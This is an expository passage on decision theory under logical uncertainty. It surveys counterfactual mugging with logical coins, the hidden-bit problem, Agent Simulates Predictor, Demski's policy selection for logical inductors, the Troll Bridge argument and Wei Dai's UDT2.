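Vladimir Slepnev makes the conflict between stages explicit in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* He imagines an AI that has to write a successor program to face the mugging. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor will have enough computing power to do so, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked, which is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half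 will accept the bet, so it will write a successor that hands over $100 despite having a proof that the digit is even, which may be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

For a plain bet on a digit, the early stage would rather compute the digit before choosing. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev concludes that the right theory should pay in the mugging but compute the digit for a straight bet. The early stage therefore wants the later stage to use its knowledge of the digit in the bet but disregard it in the mugging.

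### What would the agent do if the digit were different?

The logical version of the mugging may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails". But an agent that computes the digit itself would never find that it is even.

In Nesov's solution, Omega replaces the part of the agent's program that computes the parity with the opposite answer, then runs the rest. This is straightforward if a single procedure supplies everything the program knows about the digit. It is much harder for a fact such as "1 is odd", which affects reasoning almost everywhere. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objected that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true, because the result would depend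 on how Omega was programmed. An agent that knew the details might rewrite itself to suit them. The commenter concluded that if decision theories had to handle such problems, none would be reflectively consistent.

The same commenter pointed out a version that avoids this difficulty. Omega can ask what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was even, and find out by running the program on that input. The stages still disagree, as long as the agent believes what it is told.

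Slepnev favoured another approach, suggested by a commenter on his post. Omega would assume that the digit is even, look for proofs that the agent pays and proofs that it refuses, and accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Someone asked why an agent should lose out just because the digit's parity had a very short proof. One possible reply is that a fact only counts as a logical coin if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. On that view, nobody should expect an agent to pay because of a statement like "1 ≠ 1", which it could have refuted before making any commitment.

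### A bit that the predictor can't see

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version of the problem for agents that learn from experience. The agent faces a series of rounds, each with a bit b that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit when it chooses. The predictor is much more powerful but doesn't know the bit. The agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is

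U = (A + 100 × b × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

where A is the number it takes and Q(A = 5 | b = 0) is the predictor's probability that it takes 5 if the bit is 0. In other words, the agent always receives the number it takes. When the bit is 1, it also receives up to 100 for what the predictor thinks it would have done if the bit had been 0.

If the predictor judges the agent correctly, the four possible policies have these payoffs, in thousandths:

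| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 if b = 0 and 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent can't learn the value of an action it never takes, so Garrabrant has it occasionally try each action at random. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect the payoff, and taking 10 gains 5 more than taking 5. When the bit is 1, the prediction has a large effect on the payoff, but it is about what the agent would do if the bit were 0. The agent's current action can't change that prediction, so taking 10 still gains 5 more. The agent learns to take 10 almost every time and averages about 10.

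Before it knows the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking 5 whenever the bit is 0. This would leave it 5 worse off half the time and 100 better off the other half, an average gain of 47.5. If it assigns probability p to the bit being 1, the commitment is worthwhile when 100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 1/21. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, the property that an agent would not choose to replace its decision procedure with another.

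Knowing the bit leaves the agent worse off than if it could never learn it, even though the information is free. An agent that didn't know the bit could only take 5 every time or 10 every time. Because the predictor can foresee even its random trials, the agent would discover that taking 5 pays more, and would average 55 instead of the 10 it averages when it knows the bit.

The bit is still useful because the best policy depends on it. Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement for Good's theorem that fits this case. They say that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, even if it never learns the answer. For instance, someone could program a computer to bet on a coin according to what the coin is made of, without ever finding out the material. Having more ways to make its action depend on the answer can't make the agent's best option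 worse, because it can always choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. In the hidden-bit problem, the agent would like a device that reads the bit and takes 5 or 10 accordingly, but it does badly when it reads the bit itself and then decides.

Garrabrant argues that similar situations are common, though these payoffs may look contrived. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even if others think less of them for it, so that refusing won't give anything away when they do have a secret. In poker, too, a player's best move with one hand depends on what opponents think the player would do with other hands.

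A Bayesian could solve the hidden-bit problem with updateless decision theory by using its prior probability of one half for the bit. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine this solution with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no comparable prior to go back to.

### When the agent can compute the forecast

The third problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent loses money because it can work out what the predictor has done. In the original, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already inside.

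The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the same kind of problem arises with programmers who can predict an agent with 90% accuracy. In Newcomb's problem with such a predictor, an agent that takes one box would get $900,000 on average, and an agent that takes both would get $101,000. A predictor this accurate could have much less computing power than the agent.

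This makes possible a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) introduces with a description by the writer Gary Drescher. Before the agent computes the forecast, it doesn't know whether the opaque box is full and can treat the forecast as closely tied to its own choice, so it has good reason to take only the opaque box. If it keeps thinking, it can work out the forecast and therefore what is in the box. Taking both boxes then seems to gain it an extra $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's calculations, but it can realize that the agent will work out the forecast and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

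Looking inside the box would have the same effect. Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may open the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. An evidential agent will turn the offer down, because an agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor will have left the opaque box empty. Good's formula nevertheless gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. If the agent is confident that it will refuse to look and will take one box, it is also confident that the box is full, and the formula holds that probability fixed when it calculates the value of looking.

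*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* also works through two formal models in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

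In the first model, the agent uses ZFC but searches only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't run through the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. It follows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and receives the money.

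The second model reverses the roles. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches Peano arithmetic without a limit. Since the predictor's search is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove its outcome by tracing each step. If the predictor fills the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds nothing better, and still takes both. The predictor can prove within its length limit that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

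The agent in the second model has more computing power and earns a thousandth as much. A commenter noted that its axioms also can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may be right not to trust the forecast and to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent could prove that taking one box leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000. Because the models differ in both computing power and trust, they don't show how much of the loss comes from thinking longer.

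### Gains in the actual world and gains on average

In all three problems, an early commitment is worth more than a late choice, but the reasons to honour it later are not equally strong. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) distinguishes between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases. In an all-upside case, the agent that chooses from the earlier standpoint does better in the very situation it is in. In a mixed-upside case, some of the gain goes to versions of the agent in situations that it now knows are not real. Agent Simulates Predictor is all-upside and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside. By the same test, the hidden-bit problem is also mixed-upside:

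| Problem | Committed agent, favourable case | Committed agent, unfavourable case | Agent that chooses late | When the commitment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a digit of pi | +$10,000 | −$100 | $0 in both cases | If p > 1/101 |
| Hidden bit (thousandths) | 110 | 5 | 10 in both cases | If p > 1/21 |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | $1,000,000 | None | $1,000 | Whatever the agent's probabilities |

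The last column matters most for a reasoner that is still computing. In the first two problems, p changes as the agent thinks, and the value of the commitment changes with it. An agent that wants to honour such a commitment needs a reason to prefer the earlier value of p. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has no probability to choose, as long as the predictor can tell what the agent is committed to. A committed agent gets $1,000,000, while an uncommitted one gets $1,000.

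A commenter argued that the gain goes to a different possible self in both types of case. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that faces Omega's request exists whether or not it pays. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that has worked out that the opaque box is full would make its own situation impossible by taking both boxes, because the predictor would then have left the box empty. Demski agreed that a commitment rules out some possible worlds in both cases, but said this is certain to be an improvement only in all-upside cases and is a gamble in mixed-upside ones. Under logical uncertainty, it is unclear which probabilities to use for the gamble, so he thought it plausible that the two types need different methods, with a firm guarantee for all-upside cases and a weaker one for the rest.

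Another commenter saw no reason to accept less than full updatelessness. The commenter argued that any agent expecting a mugging tomorrow would turn itself into one that pays today, if it could. An agent able to rewrite itself would therefore soon abandon a theory under which it would refuse to pay. Demski replied that full updatelessness, however desirable, might be impossible to combine with logical induction. His rough view was that we want it for all-upside cases, but that it fails for mixed-upside cases when the uncertainty is logical.

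### Choosing too early

An agent could avoid regretting its later knowledge by choosing a policy very early, but a policy based on a logical inductor's first beliefs can be terrible. In a mugging with a logical coin, as Demski put it, we want the agent to ignore enough of what it has computed that it gives Omega the money, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and does something random.

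Early beliefs also leave an agent open to exploitation. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined Omega asking for a dollar because it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. An agent that chose its policy before working out that the second prime is 3 might agree to pay. The commenter later considered an Omega that searches for complicated false statements. If it offers the usual terms, $10,000 to the agent if the statement is true and $100 from the agent if it is false, an agent that gives each statement a probability of one half will value every deal at $4,950 and lose $100 every time. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play the game doesn't depend on the digit. If Omega is equally likely to pick true and false statements, paying on the false ones can be part of a profitable policy. An agent therefore needs to know something about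 how Omega picks its statements before it can sensibly commit to paying.

The agent also has to know that the logical coin is hard to compute. In a commenter's model, the agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find medium-length ones, and the coin's value has only a long proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. With short proofs alone, it can't rule out that Omega will find a medium-length proof of the coin's value, so it doesn't know whether its behaviour will affect the reward. Someone replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience that certain kinds of question are hard, just as cryptographers assume that some problems are, and the commenter accepted that this might be right.

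Even an agent with sensible early beliefs may have no obvious point to stop thinking. The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* includes the question of how many tests an agent should use if the logical coin is whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it is not. An agent that knows nothing about primes might give each answer a probability of one half and value a commitment to pay at $4,950. If it knows how rare primes of that size are, it gives "prime" a probability of about 0.44%, and the commitment is worth −$56. If it then finds that the number is odd, the probability doubles and the value rises to −$12. If it also finds that 3 does not divide the number, the probability reaches about 1.3% and the value rises to +$32. If a full test then shows that the number is not prime, the value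 falls to −$100.

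## Can a policy be fixed early and carried out with later knowledge?

A logical inductor's early beliefs may be too poor to guide a choice, and its later beliefs may include facts that the agent would do better to disregard. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed using both. The agent uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how it responds to everything it works out later. He called this a "dirty trick" that offered little insight, but he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once.

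### The algorithm

The method needs a function f for which f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n. An agent facing problem n goes through four steps:

1. Run the logical inductor to stage f(n).
2. Find the policy with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs at that stage.
3. Run the inductor on to stage n.
4. Give P_n to the chosen policy, which returns an action.

A policy here is a program that takes the whole list of probabilities P_n as input. One such program returns the action with the highest expected utility under P_n, so it behaves like an agent that acts on its latest beliefs. Another gives Omega the $100 regardless of the probabilities P_n assigns to claims about the digit.

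In symbols, let m stand for f(n) and let Π_n be the set of policies that the agent considers for problem n. Then

best_n = the policy p in Π_n for which E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy_x = p] is highest,

policy_n = a random member of Π_n if exploration_n occurs, and best_n otherwise,

A(n) = policy_n(P_n).

U(n) is the agent's utility in problem n, A(n) is its action, and exploration_n is a rare event in which the agent tries a random policy.

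The first formula refers to an unspecified problem x instead of n. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, a policy chosen at stage 1,000 is for a problem whose number has about 300 digits, and the inductor may not yet have prices for sentences that long. The agent therefore estimates how well a policy does in "a problem whose policy is chosen at stage m", which takes few more symbols to write than m. Demski assumes that the inductor cannot be exploited by traders with exponential time, instead of the usual polynomial time, so that its beliefs about such sentences become good in the long run. The agent loses little by leaving x unspecified, because the policy can look up sentences about the actual n when it runs.

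If the early stage may choose any program, the method could amount to telling the agent to write whatever successor it likes. Demski thought it was not quite that, because the policies that do well in the known problems are short and rely on P_n for most of the computation. Maximizing expected utility, for example, only requires comparing the expected value of each action. He thought it sensible to limit how long a policy may run, but set no limit because his main claims didn't need one.

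### Adding policies slowly

The set Π_n has to grow with n, or it might never include the best policy. But it can't grow too fast, because the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, and the highest estimates tend to be the biggest overestimates. Suppose 1,000 new policies are each worth 10, and the inductor's first estimates of them are scattered between 0 and 20. The agent will choose a policy it values at nearly 20 and will get 10. The estimate for each policy improves over time, but if new policies keep arriving in large enough numbers, some of them will always have first estimates that are far too high.

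A logical inductor can't keep overvaluing the policies that the agent picks if a trader can profit from the error. Suppose these policies turn out to be worth less than their estimates by an average of δ. A trader can list every policy whose estimate is within ε of the highest, where ε is smaller than δ, and bet that all of them are overvalued. The trader doesn't need to know which one the agent will choose, but it must have time to make the list, and at this early stage its time is only polynomial in f(n). So Π_n must grow slowly enough for the trader to finish the list in time while ε shrinks. Demski did not work out how fast Π_n can grow and said only that a suitable rate quite likely exists. His claim that the agent ends up with the best policy depends on this unproved step.

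### Why the agent has to experiment

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. An agent that uses a logical inductor to compare the two can take $5 forever. It rates each action by the utility it expects if it takes that action, and traders influence these ratings with conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition turns out false. A rich trader can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5, the bet is cancelled, and the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round. No trader exploits these prices, so they are consistent with the logical induction criterion.

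The remedy is to make the agent try each option occasionally. Each time the agent takes the $10, the trader loses money, and if this happens often enough, the trader runs out. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, explains that the exploration probabilities must add up to infinity. An agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ at step n will explore only once in total on average, and a wealthy trader can survive that. Even an infinite sum may not be enough. If the agent explores with probability 1/n, the sum is infinite, but the probabilities at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on add up to only 1, so a trader could suppress the better option at those steps.

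A deterministic agent can use its own predictions to generate the randomness it needs for exploration. It explores whenever the inductor assigns a probability below ε to the statement that it will explore this time. That probability is also the price at which traders can buy or sell the statement. If the price stayed below ε, the agent would explore every time and a trader could profit by buying; if it stayed above ε, the agent would never explore and a trader could profit by selling. So the price must settle near ε, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in when the agent explores. In policy selection, the relevant price is the one at stage f(n), when the policy is chosen. The inductor can't foresee at that stage when the agent will explore, but anyone who runs it for longer can.

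Demski's earlier post *Predictable Exploration* explains the reason for this arrangement. Ordinary random trials show an agent what happens when it does something unexpected. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that usually takes one box but takes both at random finds $1,001,000, because the predictor didn't foresee it. The agent concludes that taking both boxes pays more, which is false for an agent that does so predictably. If the predictor can foresee the trials, the agent learns how the predictor responds to each way of behaving.

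The agent also has to try policies rather than single actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that experiments by predictably cooperating invites the other player to defect. It can instead try a policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate. Demski called this policy NicerBot.

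### A digit that takes a million stages

Demski claims that with a logical coin, the agent converges to paying Omega as long as the coin is too hard for the inductor to compute by stage f(n). At that stage, a policy of paying still has a higher expected value than refusing, and the agent carries it out even though P_n already reflects the coin's outcome.

Suppose, for example, that the coin is the parity of a digit that the inductor works out at stage 1,000,000, and that the digit is even. The agent acts at stage 100,000,000, long after learning this. As in the mugging above, the payoffs are $10,000 if the digit is odd and −$100 if it is even.

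| Stage f(n) at which the agent chooses its policy | Belief about the digit at that stage | Value of a policy of paying at that stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Possibly nonsense | Could be anything | Unpredictable, as it may not understand the rules |
| 1,000 | Odd and even equally likely, if its beliefs have become sensible | +$4,950 | Pays |
| 10,000,000 | Certainly even | −$100 | Refuses |

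The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee the "if" condition in the middle row, and a slow-growing function such as the logarithm makes that row hard to reach. The base-2 logarithm of 100,000,000 is about 27, so an agent that runs the inductor for 100,000,000 stages would choose its policy at stage 27. To choose its policy at stage 1,000, the agent would need to run the inductor for about 10³⁰¹ stages.

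If f keeps growing, it eventually passes the stage at which the inductor works out any given digit, and from then on the agent refuses to pay. Demski's claim therefore concerns a sequence of coins that get harder as n grows, each too hard for the inductor to work out by stage f(n). A slower-growing f lets the agent pay on easier coins, but its policies take longer to become reasonable. He considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that honours bets on easily computed facts has to take seriously some possibilities that a little more thought would show to be absurd.

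Policy selection handles Slepnev's contrast between a mugging and a plain bet, because under a single policy the agent can ignore the digit in the mugging and look it up in P_n for the bet.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then, or commit to ignoring the coin. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognize a mugging. Ignoring the coin would work in this case, but he doubted that all information can be divided into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy can specify any response to a fact, including one between fully using it and ignoring it.

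### Other problems with predictors

The proof-based version of Agent Simulates Predictor distinguishes between having more computing power and having stronger axioms. Demski points out that this distinction disappears with logical inductors, because one that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger systems. He gives the agent n stages of computation and the predictor g(n) < n stages, and the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n). If g(n) is small enough, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor does. If f(n) is small enough relative to g(n), the predictor can also work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it. The agent therefore does best to choose a policy of predictably taking one box.

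The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the opaque box. Suppose it puts in $1,000,000 whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. The agent can then take only the opaque box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent does best by always taking only the opaque box. Each percentage point increase in the probability adds $10,000 to the opaque box and costs the agent an average of $10 from the transparent one.

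A comment under *Predictable Exploration* argues that an agent that searches for proofs can't easily copy this solution. It would have to stop searching early enough that the predictor can still prove what it will choose, but late enough that it has already proved that the predictor makes no mistakes. A version of Löb's theorem (explained below) for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a point exists. The comment expects a logical inductor to have a suitable stopping point, because it only needs to trust the predictor, which it can learn to do from experience.

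Demski's flower-planting problem has the same structure. Someone builds an agent, examines its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose to plant if it doesn't yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists. But if its deductive process contains axioms or sense data from which it can infer that it exists, it may already know this by stage f(n), and policy selection can then fail however slowly f grows.

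*Termite Dilemma* describes XOR blackmail, in which the decisive information is a letter from an honest and highly reliable predictor to the owner of an apartment complex. The letter says that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An evidential agent pays, because once the letter has come, paying is a sign that there are no termites. Causal decision theory and the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory* both recommend not paying.

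Paying is a bad policy when judged before any letter arrives. Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. If the owner's policy is to pay, the letter comes exactly when the building has no termites, so the expected cost is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. If the policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and the expected cost is $10,000. The policy affects when the letter comes but not the chance of termites.

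To model this, Demski adds the letter to the agent's deductive process. The predictor consults a simulated copy of the agent whose deductive process always contains the letter, even if no real letter goes out. Demski concludes that policy selection converges to refusing to pay. He states no condition on f here, but the argument works only if stage f(n) comes before the letter. If the deductive process already contained the letter at that stage, the agent would reason like the evidential agent and choose to pay.

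Demski was much less certain about games between such agents. He thought NicerBot was a plausible outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though two agents using it are not in equilibrium, since each could gain by cooperating slightly less often. He also expected the results to change dramatically if the players had different functions f, which would make the choice of f strategically important.

### The Troll Bridge argument

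For most of these problems, a slower-growing f extends the method to harder cases. Demski described one problem that he was fairly sure no growing f would solve, and credited the ideas mainly to the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows it up if and only if the agent crosses as part of a random trial. Staying put is worth 5, crossing by choice 10, and crossing in a trial 0.

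An agent that starts out expecting the bridge to explode never learns otherwise, because it crosses only during trials and the bridge explodes each time. This is a familiar problem of unlucky initial beliefs, and a more optimistic agent would avoid it. But the Troll Bridge argument is meant to show that even an agent that starts by crossing successfully will eventually stop.

It uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. Suppose such a system proves "if this system has a proof of X, then X is true". According to the theorem, the system then proves X itself. Here, X is the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

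1. Suppose the deductive process has produced a proof of X by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either this is a trial, or the policy it judged best told it to cross.
3. If n is large enough, the inductor's beliefs at stage f(n) respect the proof. It values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy is to stay.
4. The agent must therefore be crossing in a trial, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
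5. It follows that if there is a proof of X by stage f(n), then X is true.
6. The agent can follow this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, it proves X without needing any of the suppositions.
7. It now expects to get 0 if it crosses, so it stays put except in trials.

Accepting the conclusion makes it true, because the agent then crosses only in trials, where it gets 0. But if it ignored the argument and chose to cross, it would get 10, since the troll never threatened to punish a deliberate crossing.

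Slowing f down doesn't help, because the argument doesn't get harder as n grows, whereas a sequence of logical coins can. As long as f(n) keeps increasing, some stage will find the proof. If f stopped increasing, the agent might never find it, but it would also be stuck with the beliefs of one early stage. If an inductor starts out optimistic, its early stages expect to gain by crossing and would overrule the later stages that refuse if they could, so Troll Bridge is a failure of consistency over time as well as a loss of 5 in each round.

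Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, did not believe it. Christiano warned that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both need very careful handling. The usual form of the theorem covers proofs of any length, but the argument concerns proofs that appear by stage f(n), so a rigorous version would need a form of the theorem for limited searches. He suggested testing the argument on an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth strongly favours crossing.

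Demski replied that in some logical inductors, a statement's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the deductive process proves it. A proof that crossing is bad would then immediately wipe out the wealthy trader, which supports step 3. He said he would be surprised if the result were much different for inductors that come to believe proofs quickly instead of immediately. But he admitted that this difference might block the argument and that someone should check it more thoroughly.

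The doubt about step 3 was reasonable. *Passing Troll Bridge* (Diffractor, 2018) constructs a logical inductor that seems to cross, given the right initial traders. The inductor limits how much a trader can bet, so a proof that crossing is bad may not convince the agent. Diffractor called the solution "horribly hacky" and left one step unproved. If the construction works, the Troll Bridge argument doesn't apply to every logical inductor, though it may still apply to the usual ones.

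Demski later questioned this escape in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), noting that an inductor that is slow to accept proofs leaves money for traders to take. By the usual standards for good beliefs, the inductor should therefore follow proofs more closely, but that would make the agent refuse to cross.

Demski would rather let the beliefs follow proofs fully and change how the agent uses them. The agent would keep a separate estimate of what would happen if it crossed. This estimate would normally agree with its expectation conditional on crossing, but a proof of X would not force it down to 0. Supposing that X is provable would then no longer imply that the agent stays put, so the argument would fail at step 3. With no proof of X, the two estimates could agree. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed a theory that works this way, and he said that none of the proposals in the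 post would deal with counterfactual mugging. Policy selection addresses that problem but apparently not Troll Bridge.

### Which stage should choose?

With policy selection, the final stage n can safely come late, because the policy determines how the agent uses what it knows by then. The deliberation length that matters is now f(n), the stage at which the policy is chosen. Demski offers no principled way to find a stage that is neither too early nor too late, and no proof that a given problem has one. He said he would be surprised if there were a principled answer for the best choice of f, but also if nothing formal could be said about it.

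Demski's account of what an early stage contributes suggests why an answer is hard to find. Someone outside a decision problem can ask how different agents would do in it, and so see what each policy would lead to. An agent inside the problem, if it knows enough, sees only what is actually the case. Going back to an early stage gives it something like the outsider's view, in which several policies are still possible. Each stage gives a slightly different view, depending on how much the agent has computed by then. Demski thought that some of these views have most of the properties we want but that none stands out as the correct one.

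Policy selection therefore satisfies endorsement only from the standpoint of stage f(n), because the agent carries out the policy it rated highest at that stage. At other stages, it may well prefer a different policy. In the digit example, if f(n) is 10,000,000, the agent refuses to pay, though at stage 1,000 it would have preferred to pay. If f(n) is 1,000, it pays, though at stage 10,000,000 it would prefer to keep the $100.

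Demski also considered whether an agent of this kind would want to replace itself partway through a series of decisions. His basic algorithm doesn't raise this question, because the agent facing problem n cares only about its utility in that problem. He therefore extended it so that one policy covers a whole series of choices. At step i of problem n, the agent performs

A(n, i) = policy_n(O_(n, i)),

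where O_(n, i) contains its observations so far and the beliefs of an inductor that has run for some number of stages. He set aside cases where the agent would rewrite itself simply to run faster, or because Omega offers a large reward for doing so.

Demski then conjectured that "some kind of temporal consistency result could be proved" for the policy that the agent initially selects. Suppose this policy would benefit from replacing itself with another that runs about as fast. It could get the same benefit without a replacement by looking up the inductor's beliefs about what the other policy would do, and doing that. A proof would probably need a limit on how long policies may run, which the main algorithm doesn't impose. Demski gave no proof, and the statement of the result remains vague.

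The conjectured result would also be weaker than it sounds, because the policy is fixed early. Suppose the policy chosen at stage 1,000 tells the agent to pay Omega, and at stage 5,000 the inductor finds strong evidence that Omega asks only about digits it already knows to be even. The agent can act on this evidence if the policy includes an instruction for it. Otherwise the agent still pays. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to produce one.

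In a follow-up post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski observes that the early commitment need not be so rigid, because the agent can choose a policy of waiting until it has thought longer. This makes the method resemble UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent decides for itself how long to think before it chooses a policy. But the agent has to recognize at the early stage that its beliefs are poor, and logical induction gives essentially no guarantee that it will. Demski's ideal is an early state of belief that already reflects all the possibilities that later computation might reveal, so that the policy that looks best under those beliefs responds sensibly to each possibility, but nobody had found such a state.

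### Using an even earlier stage to choose

Around 2024, the researcher Richard Ngo commented on Demski's 2017 post, suggesting a way to choose how to use the early stage. An agent could run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use its beliefs there to decide how to use stage f(n), which would then decide how to use stage n. Demski had briefly considered longer chains of this kind in *Predictable Exploration*, where an agent decides how to decide how to decide. He saw that they do not settle which stage should be the earliest to have any power.

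In the digit example, suppose f(n) is n raised to the power 3/8, so that an agent acting at stage 100,000,000 chooses its policy at stage 1,000. With Ngo's extra level, the agent decides at stage 13 what it may do at stage 1,000. It is hardly better placed to decide this at stage 13 than at stage 10, when its beliefs might be nonsense. If it decides badly, it may never use the better beliefs it has at stage 1,000.

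Martín Soto, who works on updatelessness, replied to Ngo that extra levels can help in particular cases by giving the agent more protection against learning things it would be better off disregarding. But they also expose it to more silly decisions by a very early stage, so the trade-off remains, as does the question of how fast f should grow. Soto argued that no method can solve the problem in full generality, because a stage is too early if it has taken in too little information and too late if it has taken in too much. To avoid both, an agent would have to know in advance which information to take in. It could know this only by having already thought for a long time, in which case it has taken everything in, or by being lucky with its initial beliefs.

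This argument is informal, and it doesn't exclude a choice of f that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski answered Ngo that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that disregards too much of what it learns could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, because it still treats them as possible, while one that disregards too little could miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in a multiverse who reason as it does. Soto agreed that we should look for a good f in human starting beliefs and the situations we actually face, not in a general theorem.

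## Can the agent decide for itself when to stop thinking?

In policy selection, whoever builds the agent decides when it will fix its policy. Six years earlier, in January 2011, Wei Dai had sketched UDT2 on a private mailing list. This version of updateless decision theory leaves the timing to the agent, which chooses a program to turn itself into and how many steps of computation to spend before doing so. Dai later reposted the idea in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, adding that he was not very happy with it.

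### A Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal time

Dai's motivating case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two UDT 1.0 or UDT 1.1 agents play once. Both know that agent A must answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation and that agent B has 3↑↑↑3 steps, a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s high. He gives no payoffs, but these will do:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
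| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If neither agent could work out the other's answer, each might treat the other's choice as tied to its own, because they reason in the same way, and both would cooperate. But B has enough time to run A's whole program, so while working out the consequences of its own options, it is likely to come across a proof of what A will do. B's choice then no longer seems to affect A's, so B defects. If A foresees this, it has no reason to cooperate either, and both get 1. Dai called this problem "unintentional simulation".

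In his solution, A turns itself into a program K instead of choosing a move directly. K simulates the original agents A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within some time limit.

If A does this, B may still discover it by simulation, but B will then learn that A will cooperate only if B becomes K too. B gets 3 if it becomes K in time and at most 1 if it does anything else, because A's copy of K will then defect. So knowing what A has done no longer gives B a reason to defect. K doesn't have to simulate copies of itself endlessly, because it only runs the original programs until they turn into K or time runs out.

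The time limit can't be very long. A's copy of K has to finish simulating B within A's 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so B must commit after using a tiny fraction of its own time. The agents must also arrive at the same program. Versions of K with limits of 10⁵⁰ and 10⁶⁰ steps are different programs, and if A becomes one and B becomes the other, both will defect.

### The interrupt scheme

UDT2 changes the earlier theories in two ways. The agent chooses among programs it could become, and it considers the consequences of the time it spends choosing. Dai pointed out that an agent needs the first change anyway to improve itself, and the second to use its computing power efficiently.

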